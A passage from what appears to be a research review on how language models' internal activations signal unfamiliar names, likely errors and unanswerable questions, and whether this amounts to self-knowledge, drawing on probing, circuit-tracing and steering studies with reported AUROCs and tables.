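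An ordinary probe on Qwen's activations did at least as well, with an AUROC of 0.89, though the difference was not statistically significant. This fits other results on sparse autoencoders. *Position* (2025), which argues for using them to discover unexpected concepts, reports that two large evaluations found them no better than simple methods at detecting known concepts or steering models. Several methods can therefore detect the familiarity signal, but there is no strong reason to think that one autoencoder feature captures exactly what the model uses.

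### Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default

A feature alone does not explain how a model gets from a name to an answer or a refusal. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps in between for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

They used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The researchers train a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, built from interpretable features (30 million for Haiku). They run a prompt through this "replacement model" and draw a graph of which features raised or lowered the activity of which others. The replacement is only an approximation, so the graph is a hypothesis about the real model. They test it by changing the same features in Claude itself and checking whether the reply changes as the graph predicts.

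One of their prompts was about which sport Michael Batkin plays. When Claude was continuing the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", a reasonable guess because the next words would usually name some sport. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Claude apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

In the graph for the apology, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly towards apologising. Features that are active whenever a user addresses the assistant, whatever the question, boosted the "can't answer" group. So did "unfamiliar name" features, which also seem to be on by default when a name appears. In this account, Claude declines to answer unless something prevents it from doing so.

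When Claude was asked about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which may be what marks a name as known. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the sport features and Claude's specific associations with Jordan then led to "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly, and both results fit the graph. When they activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing the same features in the Jordan question sometimes made Claude reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

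Other results fit this account less well. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also generally had to set features well above their values on the original prompts to change a reply, and they took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

It is also unclear how widely this account applies. The researchers say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present successful cases. Tracing a few questions can show that such a circuit exists, but not how often it determines Claude's replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also two years old, and newer models may work differently.

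### A familiar name with a missing fact

The circuit suggests a specific way for a model to hallucinate. The "known entity" features respond to a name, but answering a question requires a particular fact. If the name is familiar, the features may remove the model's tendency to decline even when it lacks that fact.

Lindsey and colleagues found a case of this when they asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the Anthropic study, Claude said it could not confidently name one.

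In the Batson question, none of the "known answer" features that the researchers identified were active. In the Karpathy question, several were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers weakened these "known answer" features enough, Claude declined to answer. Claude's familiarity with Karpathy's name had apparently allowed it to answer, and its knowledge of his field made the false answer plausible.

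Claude may have learned the title of a Karpathy paper and failed to retrieve it, so one wrong answer does not prove that it never learned any. Either way, the "known answer" features were active when Claude had no correct answer ready.

The labels in the Gemma experiments have a similar weakness. A film counts as known once the model gets two details about it right, even if the model gets the director or release date wrong. A perfect detector of known names would therefore still not identify which details the model was missing. In the birthday example, DeepSeek-V3 may have recognised Adam Kalai's name because he is a published computer scientist, without having learned his birthday. That could explain why it guessed, but nobody has traced how the model produced those three replies.

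Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about calling the mechanism self-knowledge. They write that Claude may only be making a plausible guess about what it is likely to know, based on the names in the question. People also rely on familiarity when they judge what they know, and can make the same kind of mistake.

### Does the model use the feature?

The steering experiments show that a model responds when someone changes a feature, but they don't establish that the feature normally controls its behaviour. A large enough change could produce effects that never occur in normal use. This is a serious concern for the Gemma experiments, where the steering was about twice the size of the model's whole activation at the point where it was applied.

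In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li checked the published Gemma 2 2B features in October 2026. They first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown names, and the share the model declined rose from 33% to 79%. The original study had counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which would have given 92% here. A reply can contain such a phrase and still answer the question, so some of the "nearly 100%" effect came from the scoring, but the remaining effect was still large.

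They then looked at how far the steering had pushed the "unknown" feature. When the model read these questions normally, the feature's median value was about 5 and its highest was 32. Steering raised it to about 118. On a new set of 400 questions, Che and Li set the feature to chosen values at the last token of the name only:

| Value of the "unknown" feature | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Left as it was | 37.0% |
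| 15.5, near the top of its normal range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value reached by steering | 49.0% |

The increase of 1.5 points within the normal range was too small to distinguish from zero. Only the extreme value had a clear effect, and that effect was smaller than in the original experiment, which steered at several tokens.

Che and Li also swapped values between matched questions, giving a question about a known name the value a feature had in a similar question about an unknown name, and vice versa. If the feature carried the whole signal, the model would then decline the question about the known name as often as it declined the one about the unknown name. They tested the two published features and a "difference direction", which runs from the average activations for known names to the average for unknown names.

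The table gives each effect as a share of the normal difference in how often the model declined. This difference was 28 percentage points in Gemma and 45 in Llama.

| Signal exchanged | "Unknown" value put into a known-name question | "Known" value put into an unknown-name question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "unknown" feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, "known" feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, difference direction | 27% | 61% |
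| Llama, difference direction | 89% | 7% |

None of the effects for the two published features was statistically distinguishable from zero. The test can detect large effects, however. When Che and Li applied it to a set of features for singular and plural nouns in a small model, swapping the features' values accounted for about 95% of the difference in which verb form the model preferred.

The results for the difference directions are harder to interpret. In Llama, inserting the "unknown" value made the model decline almost as often as it does for an unknown name, but removing that value had little effect. Other parts of the model may carry the same information and compensate. In Gemma, removing the value had a larger effect than inserting it, so the direction seems to be one of several things the model needs in order to decline. These experiments changed only one token in one layer, so a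 weak effect does not rule out a role for the direction at other tokens or layers.

Che and Li also tested pairs of names for the same thing, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and BFP4F, which are both names for one video game. Across 500 such pairs, the model answered correctly 11.2 percentage points more often when the question used the common name. They then gave the model the rare name but copied in all the activations from the last token of the common name. This recovered 10.6 points, nearly the whole gain. Copying only the value of the "known" feature recovered none of it. The activations at the name therefore contain something that helps the model recall facts, but the "known" feature does not carry it.

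These results weaken the claim that the published features act as a switch between answering and declining. They do not weaken the broader claim that familiarity with a name affects what the model does, because larger parts of the activations did have strong effects. The doubt about a switch applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku too, since changing its replies also took unusually high values. Che and Li report that in Vicentino's replication on Qwen, steering a single feature did not improve the model's calibration, while removing several at once made it hallucinate more.

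### Detecting an unknown name without acting on it

If a model can detect an unknown name, strengthening that signal might reduce hallucinations. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that this did not work in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. From the fifth layer on, one direction in the activations separated real names from fake ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But steering the models along that direction barely changed whether they declined to answer, and it made fabrication worse. The researchers traced the problem to the part of the model that turns activations into words, where a tendency to copy the name from the question outweighed the signal that the name was unknown.

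A different direction did control refusals, but it was poor at detecting fake names. It was almost at right angles to the detection direction, with a cosine of 0.12 to 0.20 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards it raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60% in a test on new examples. These findings seem to conflict with Che and Li's Llama result, in which a direction built from known and unknown names nearly reproduced the full effect on refusals. The two groups built their directions and measured their effects differently, so the conflict may come from the methods as much as from the models.

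When a name is unfamiliar, a vaguer answer can be a sensible alternative to declining. The philosopher Paul Grice described how cooperative speakers try to be informative while saying only what they have grounds for. Someone who isn't sure of a cyclist's birthplace can say "somewhere in Australia" instead of naming a town. In August 2026, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco tested whether models fall back on vaguer but safer statements in this way (*Toward a Gricean Retreat*).

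The researchers used Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, because its training text is public. They could therefore define an unknown name by how often it appeared in that text, which is a cleaner test than counting a model's wrong answers. They took about 4,500 facts, such as people's birthplaces and companies' headquarters, and had another model invent replacement names with a similar background. In a sample, the typical real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the training text, depending on the kind of fact, while the typical invented name appeared no more than twice.

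A simple probe on the last token of the name distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. The signal was clearest just before the middle layers, much as in Gemma. A second probe, applied to the activations immediately before the answer, could predict whether the model would give a specific answer, such as "Victoria", or a general one, such as "a region in Australia".

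Both kinds of information were therefore present, but the models did not combine them. They overwhelmingly gave specific answers for both real and invented names, and those for invented names were almost certain to be fabricated. To check whether an unlucky first word had committed the models to specific answers, the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to complete answers. The larger models still gave a wrong specific answer a higher probability than a correct general one, while the smallest did the opposite. Adding more background about the person or company strengthened the preference for specific answers.

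There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The general answers included phrases such as "his hometown", and encyclopedias rarely say that someone was born in his hometown. A model trained to predict text would probably give such a sentence a low probability, whatever it knows about the name. Pythia has also had no post-training to make it decline or hedge. Its behaviour resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's when Claude continued the bare sentence about Michael Batkin with "Pickleball". Claude declined to guess only when a user asked the same question in a chat.

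## Do a model's activations show an error that its words do not?

A model can recognise a name without having stored the fact needed to answer a question about it, so a signal that the name is familiar misses some errors. Researchers have therefore trained probes on whole answers to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. If a probe flags a wrong answer that sounds certain, the activations contain information about the error that is missing from the answer.

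### How to build a correctness probe

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, put questions with known answers to a model and labelled each reply right or wrong, leaving out those in which the model declined. For each reply, they recorded the activations at one token and one layer. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from these activations, and tested it on new questions. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the classifier in its simplest form:

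p = σ(w · h)

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the sum into a probability that the answer is wrong. Training adjusts only w, so the model does not change. Researchers can apply the probe to activations from the end of the question, to predict an error before the model writes anything, or to activations from the finished answer.

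Azaria and Mitchell (2023) had earlier used a small neural network instead of the linear classifier in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, and made most of the false ones by swapping a detail, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. On average, it labelled 71% of the statements correctly from the activations of Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% from those of Llama 2 7B (guessing would give 50%). When they showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it to label statements itself, it got only 54% right.

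A model might write a statement that its activations mark as false, because it produces one token at a time and cannot take any back. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a model that began a sentence with "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of". The model then wrote "Niger", but no ending would have been correct because the town is in Morocco, which is a kingdom.

However, most of the statements in this experiment were not the model's own mistakes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model often assigns low probability to made-up falsehoods, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect improbable text instead of errors. Training the probe on the model's own wrong answers, as Orgad and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

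Orgad and colleagues also found that how well a probe detects errors depends on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Earlier probes usually read the last token of the reply or of the question instead. The table gives AUROCs for the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The first row uses no probe, only the lowest score the model gave to any token of the answer itself.

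| Method | Mistral, trivia | Llama, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The probe at the answer did best in every column, though its lead over the token score on trivia was only 0.04 for Llama. The probe at the end of the question did fairly well before the model had written anything, about as well as the single Gemma feature with an AUROC of 0.73. So part of the signal concerns the question rather than the particular answer. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) examines whether that part reflects the model's own knowledge.

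### Training on one task and testing on another

A developer who installs a probe cannot know what users will ask, so the probe needs to work on kinds of questions it was not trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets, including trivia, maths, common-sense reasoning and film reviews, and tested them on the other nine. Most scored above chance. But the token scores, which need no training, usually did about as well, so training a probe on one dataset added little on another. The scoring was also generous, because it counted a reversed signal as a success by converting an AUROC of 0.3 to 0.7.

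Probes did generalise between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers concluded that models have several separate signals of correctness rather than a universal one.

More recent comparisons also show that detectors do worse on new data, though not always by much. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors for Gemma 2 9B on one set of true and hallucinated answers and tested them on trivia from another. The AUROC of Azaria and Mitchell's method fell from 0.79 to 0.64, below the 0.72 that semantic entropy reached with no training. The AUROC of the paper's own method, which uses sparse autoencoder features, fell from 0.93 to 0.80.

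*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a detector that measures how a model's activations change when the researchers alter the prompt. After training on trivia alone, it reached an AUROC of 0.85 on reading comprehension with Mistral and just over 0.7 with Qwen. A detector can therefore work on a new task, but a developer needs to test it on that task first.

### Facts a model holds but does not give

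Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to ask whether models hold more facts than they express. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers to a question above wrong ones. They pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

K depends on how the researchers score the answers. They tried three external scores, which use only the probabilities a model gives to tokens: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). An internal score can also use activations, and theirs was a linear probe applied to the activations for the question and answer together. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

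For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for the candidate answers:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
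| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Gemma would usually answer "BMW", but the probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, so it ordered all eight right-wrong pairs correctly. But it gave the highest-ranked answer a probability of only 46.5%, so a developer who rejected everything below 50% would have rejected all six answers.

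The full study covered chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It used about 1,700 questions about whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which record label represented an artist. The researchers chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. A different language model marked the answers, and in a manual check its marks were more than 99% accurate.

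The researchers also trained the probe in an unusual way, using right and wrong answers to the same question. They chose questions where the model's most likely answer was right, and paired that answer with a wrong one drawn by more random sampling. Without this pairing, most of the right answers would be to questions the model knows, and most of the wrong ones to questions it does not. A probe trained on those answers could do well by detecting which questions the model knows, without being able to tell two answers to the same question apart. The researchers did not test whether the usual training would have done worse.

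The probe gave a higher K than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and subject. The average relative gap was 40%, which would raise a K of 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at judging an answer they were shown than at producing it.

In the most extreme cases, the model never produced the answer that the probe ranked first. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of all questions. On 7.2% of all questions, the probe did this even though the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Luck could explain some of these cases if the model had produced only a few different wrong answers, but it probably doesn't explain those with hundreds.

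Such facts are stored but very hard to retrieve by ordinary sampling. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer. Orgad and colleagues had earlier let a probe choose among 30 samples. This raised accuracy most where the model showed no preference for the right answer, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions.

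*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most of this knowledge is less hidden than it seems. In its main test, models judged whether a proposed answer was valid. The difference between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the answers well, achieving 0.887 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect. Using a probe improved this result by 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion. The models gave wrong verdicts because they favoured one of the two words too strongly, and moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" corrected this.

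Gekhman and colleagues had already compared their probe with a similar score, P(True), which is also based on the model's assessment of a proposed answer. The probe still did better on obscure facts. The two results may differ because the tasks do, but both suggest that some of the information missing from a reply can be recovered from the output probabilities, without a probe. The newer paper also found that ten surface features of an answer could match or beat probes on new data, so a probe's good performance does not show that it has learned to recognise truth.

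### Questions that nobody can answer

A 2026 experiment on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B found a much wider gap between activations and behaviour. Of its 3,369 questions, 1,031 were unanswerable, for example because they were subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A probe at the last token of the question separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

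Whether a question is answerable does not depend on what the model knows. "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?" is answerable even if a model has not stored the date. The probe could therefore be right 97.4% of the time without detecting any fact missing from the model's memory. It may also have partly detected a difference in style, because the answerable questions came from existing trivia collections, while other researchers had put together the unanswerable ones separately.

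Llama also abstained on 27% of the answerable questions, slightly more often than on the unanswerable ones. Some of those abstentions may have been sensible, because the model may not have known the answer. These rates are rough, since a small language model decided which replies counted as abstentions and the manual check covered only 15 of them. Still, they give no sign that answerability affected whether the model abstained.

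Other models do better. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) compared models' tendency to answer with their tendency to abstain, just before the first word of the reply. The difference between the two matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases, and it separated answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance. But the tendency to answer was still stronger on 27% of the unanswerable questions. This share ranged from 11% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

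*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compared questions that models answered correctly, questions they answered wrongly and questions with no valid answer. Confidence in the answer separated the first group from the other two but barely distinguished those two from each other, so one confidence score cannot handle both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. A different internal signal did distinguish them, in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. It also distinguished real users' questions that contained false assumptions from those that did not. These questions came from the same source and period, so a difference in style is less likely to explain that result.

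Even answerability may involve several signals. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that a detector carried over well between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason, such as a detail missing from the question. The activations seemed to separate these questions from ones that nobody can answer, but the separation weakened when the researchers controlled for wording, so it remained unclear whether the two kinds share a signal.

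### Do the features that predict errors cause them?

A probe may predict errors from something that accompanies them but doesn't cause them. Chen and colleagues claim that HalluSAE finds features that drive hallucination. They locate the layers of Gemma 2 9B where the features of wrong answers diverge from those of right ones. They then calculate how strongly each feature in those layers pushes the output towards the wrong answer over the right one, and train a probe on the 100 strongest. One feature was most active on answers that wrongly gave the year as 1993, and another on answers that confused people in the same field, such as Tesla and Edison.

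This calculation estimates a feature's direct effect on the output, but it does not test whether changing the feature changes the answer. In October 2026, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues ran that test in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, using Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

Features at the end of the prompt predicted errors, with an average AUROC of 0.715. The researchers then checked whether each feature followed something irrelevant: the letter of the correct option, the prompt's layout, the order of the options, or properties of the text such as topic and length. A feature failed if it ranked in the top fifth on any check. They selected 55 features that passed, then removed each one, set it to its average value or strengthened it, and looked at the model's answer.

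Changing the selected features at the question or the answer options corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen features. In about 41,000 trials, the changes corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 right answers wrong. The features somewhat influenced the model's preferences, but changing them did not reliably correct its errors.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE to their models. Its features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, barely better than the 0.761 of randomly chosen features. Changing them moved the model's preferences much further than changing the other features did, but it did not correct detectably more errors. Of HalluSAE's 711 features, 95.5% failed at least one of four checks. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because a feature fails a check by ranking in the top fifth of all features. If the four checks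 were unrelated, about 59% of all features would fail at least one (1 − 0.8⁴).

The researchers changed one feature at a time in two small models and did not repeat HalluSAE's search for the best layers. An error may depend on many features acting together, which this test would miss. The audit is therefore evidence against treating single features as the cause of errors, but activations can still help predict them.

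### Errors that look like correct recall

How well a probe works also depends on why the model made its mistake. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish false answers that are guesses from those that draw on a real association. For example, a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. But if it says that Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu, was born in Chicago, it is drawing on how often his name appears near the city's.

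The researchers sorted the errors by blocking the model's attention to the name and measuring how much its predictions changed. An error counted as associated with the name if the predictions changed more than they did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B completed 12,293 factual statements, with 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table shows the AUROCs of several methods for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

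| Method | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

When the model knows little about a name, little information passes from the name to the point where the answer begins. The activations there are similar across unknown names, so these guesses are easy to detect. Other errors draw on associations the model has stored about the name. In these cases, as much information reaches that point as in correct recall, and the model is just as confident in its answer. The researchers conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is using stored associations, not whether its answer is true.

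Part of this similarity follows from the definition of associated errors as the ones that depend heavily on the name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found the same pattern when they altered activations at the name and at the last token, which had played no part in the sorting. A better probe might also separate more of these errors. Cheang and colleagues probed the last token only at the final layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues often got the best results from middle to later layers.

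Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects. Among subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated ones. Among the most viewed subjects, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated ones, so associated errors made up about 29% of the mistakes. People probably ask about these popular subjects more often.

Training Llama to decline questions had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors.

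Orgad and colleagues found a similar divide when they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. A probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for identifying those on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

Probes are therefore most useful for guesses about obscure subjects, many of which repeated sampling would also expose. They are much weaker on confident mistakes about familiar subjects, where Cheang and colleagues found that repeated sampling also works poorly. The probe in the Volvo example ranked the right answers above the tempting wrong answer, BMW, but it was given those answers to compare, and a user who receives only the reply "BMW" is not. For such mistakes, Cheang and colleagues recommend checking the answer against an outside source.

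## Is the signal self-knowledge, or only a sense of which questions are hard?

A probe that predicts a model's errors may be detecting that the model lacks a fact, or only that the question is hard. Hard questions are usually the ones whose answers the model lacks. For example, few web pages mention Adam Kalai's birthday, so almost any model will lack it. A model that declined every question about a little-known academic's birthday would nearly always be right to do so, and it could follow that rule without using any information about which facts it has learned.

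*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes several shortcuts in datasets for studying hallucination. For example, models make more errors in some subjects than in others, so a classifier can do well by recognising the subject. It can also learn to give the same verdict on every question with only two options. Such a classifier has learned about the questions, so it would be wrong about an obscure fact that a particular model happens to have stored.

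### Privileged access

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special way people know their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to go by what you do and say.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with privileged access to its own state should report that state better than another model with the same outside information. For factual questions, we can test whether a model is better than a second model at predicting which questions the first will answer correctly. If the second model does equally well, the first model's signal may be no more than a good estimate of how hard the questions are.

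A correct self-report doesn't prove that a model has self-knowledge. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own sampling temperature, the setting that makes its choice of tokens more or less random. Later work showed that the reports followed the style of the sentence, so anyone who read it could have made the same guess. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was.

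### What five models know and what they lack

If all models lacked the same facts, an estimate of a question's difficulty would be enough to predict whether a model knew the answer. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, measured how far models do lack the same facts. They wrote questions about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and put them to five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. Each model answered every question eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, as weak if at least 25% were, and otherwise as unknown. Depending on the model and the language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown.

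The researchers compared models using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose two models are tested on ten facts. Both lack facts 1 to 7, and both know fact 10. Only the first lacks fact 8, and only the second lacks fact 9.

| Sets compared | Facts in both sets | Facts in at least one set | Jaccard index | Expected by chance |
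|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts | 7 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Known facts | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The last column shows the overlap to expect in a large collection if each model lacked a random 80% of the facts.

For pairs of models from different families, the real unknown sets had a Jaccard index of 0.75 to 0.91, compared with only 0.16 to 0.61 for the known sets. Random variation in the answers does not explain the low overlap in known facts, because testing the same model twice gave an index of 0.87.

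However, the sizes of the sets explain part of the contrast. In the example, the models disagree about only two facts, and those two disagreements produce both the high index and the low one. In the real data, the known sets overlapped 5 to 12 times as much as expected by chance, and the unknown sets 1.1 to 1.6 times as much. So models share much of their ignorance, but they also tend to know the same facts, and the paper's title overstates how private their knowledge is.

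A signal could therefore predict accurately which facts a model doesn't know by tracking only how obscure they are in general, without drawing on anything specific to that model. When Aijaz and colleagues used one model's list of unknown facts to predict another's, 76% to 99% of the facts on the list were unknown to the second model too. This was 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that the second model knew none of the facts.

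Self-knowledge would show up in facts that only one of two models knows, because an estimate of difficulty is the same for both models and cannot be used to predict which one knows the fact. If two models have a Jaccard index of 0.16 for known facts, 84% of the facts known to either model are known to only one of them.

The researchers also trained probes on three of the models' activations at the end of the question. These probes separated known facts from facts the model never got right with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. The subject's popularity, measured by page views, separated them with an AUROC of at most 0.60. So the probes detected more than popularity, but page views are a crude measure of how hard a question is. A stronger test would be to predict one model's answers from another model's activations.

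### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2022 on two models with 12 billion parameters each and the same design but different training data. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection of text. The other was trained on one pass through that collection, mixed with a larger collection of lower-quality web pages. The researchers then trained each model to estimate whether it could answer a trivia question, an estimate they called P(IK), and looked at the test questions that only one of the two models answered correctly.

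| | 650 questions only model A got right | 826 questions only model B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model's P(IK) was about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it could answer. If P(IK) had measured only general difficulty, it should have been higher on the same group of questions for both models.

But this does not yet show privileged access. Model A had learned P(IK) from its own results, so it may have picked up which topics it was good at, and another model could learn that from the same results. The researchers therefore trained each model on both A's and B's results. The two models predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. B predicted its own successes better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846.

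Model B may simply have been the better predictor overall. Averaging the two comparisons cancels out any such advantage and leaves each model about 0.013 better at predicting itself. With only two models, an effect this small is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

### Questions on which models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) applied the same idea to probes trained to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probes used either that model's activations at the end of the question or those of a different model reading the same question. The main experiments covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. A further experiment added a model with 32 billion parameters.

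On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. The researchers suspected that an advantage existed but didn't show up because the models agreed so often. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a signal that one knew the answer was also a signal that the other did. They therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

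The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with a model's own activations than with the best of the other models' activations. The figures are averages over layers.

| Model | Trivia, all questions | Trivia, disagreements only | Maths, disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
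| Qwen 3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

All four models had a small but statistically significant advantage on the disputed trivia questions, but none had an advantage on the disputed maths questions. This makes sense if success in maths depends mostly on the structure of the problem, which any model can read, while success in trivia depends on what a particular model has stored. The trivia advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as expected if it comes from the model retrieving a fact.

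The choice of disputed questions may exaggerate the effect. When the second model's activations show that it can answer a question, the first model usually can too. On disputed questions that inference is always wrong, which puts the second model's probe at a disadvantage. But this disadvantage exists only if activations contain something specific to each model, so the result still counts against the view that they reflect difficulty alone.

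Most of the signal does not seem to be specific to the model, though. When the researchers reduced the factual questions to names and nouns, these words still accounted for much of the probes' success. Familiarity with the topic therefore explains much of the signal, and the part specific to the model adds a modest amount.

Another way to control for difficulty is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Once the analysis included difficulty, activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The probe of Gekhman and colleagues, which ranked "Volvo" above "BMW", passed a similar test. Both results suggest that activations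 contain information about a particular answer as well as about the question.

### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

Probes don't show whether the model can use this information to answer questions about itself. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by asking models to predict their own replies. For example, they asked a model whether it would answer with an odd or an even number if told to continue a given sequence. They then gave it the sequence in a separate conversation to check its prediction.

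Without training, the models did no better than always predicting the most common type of reply. After they were trained on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on six new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

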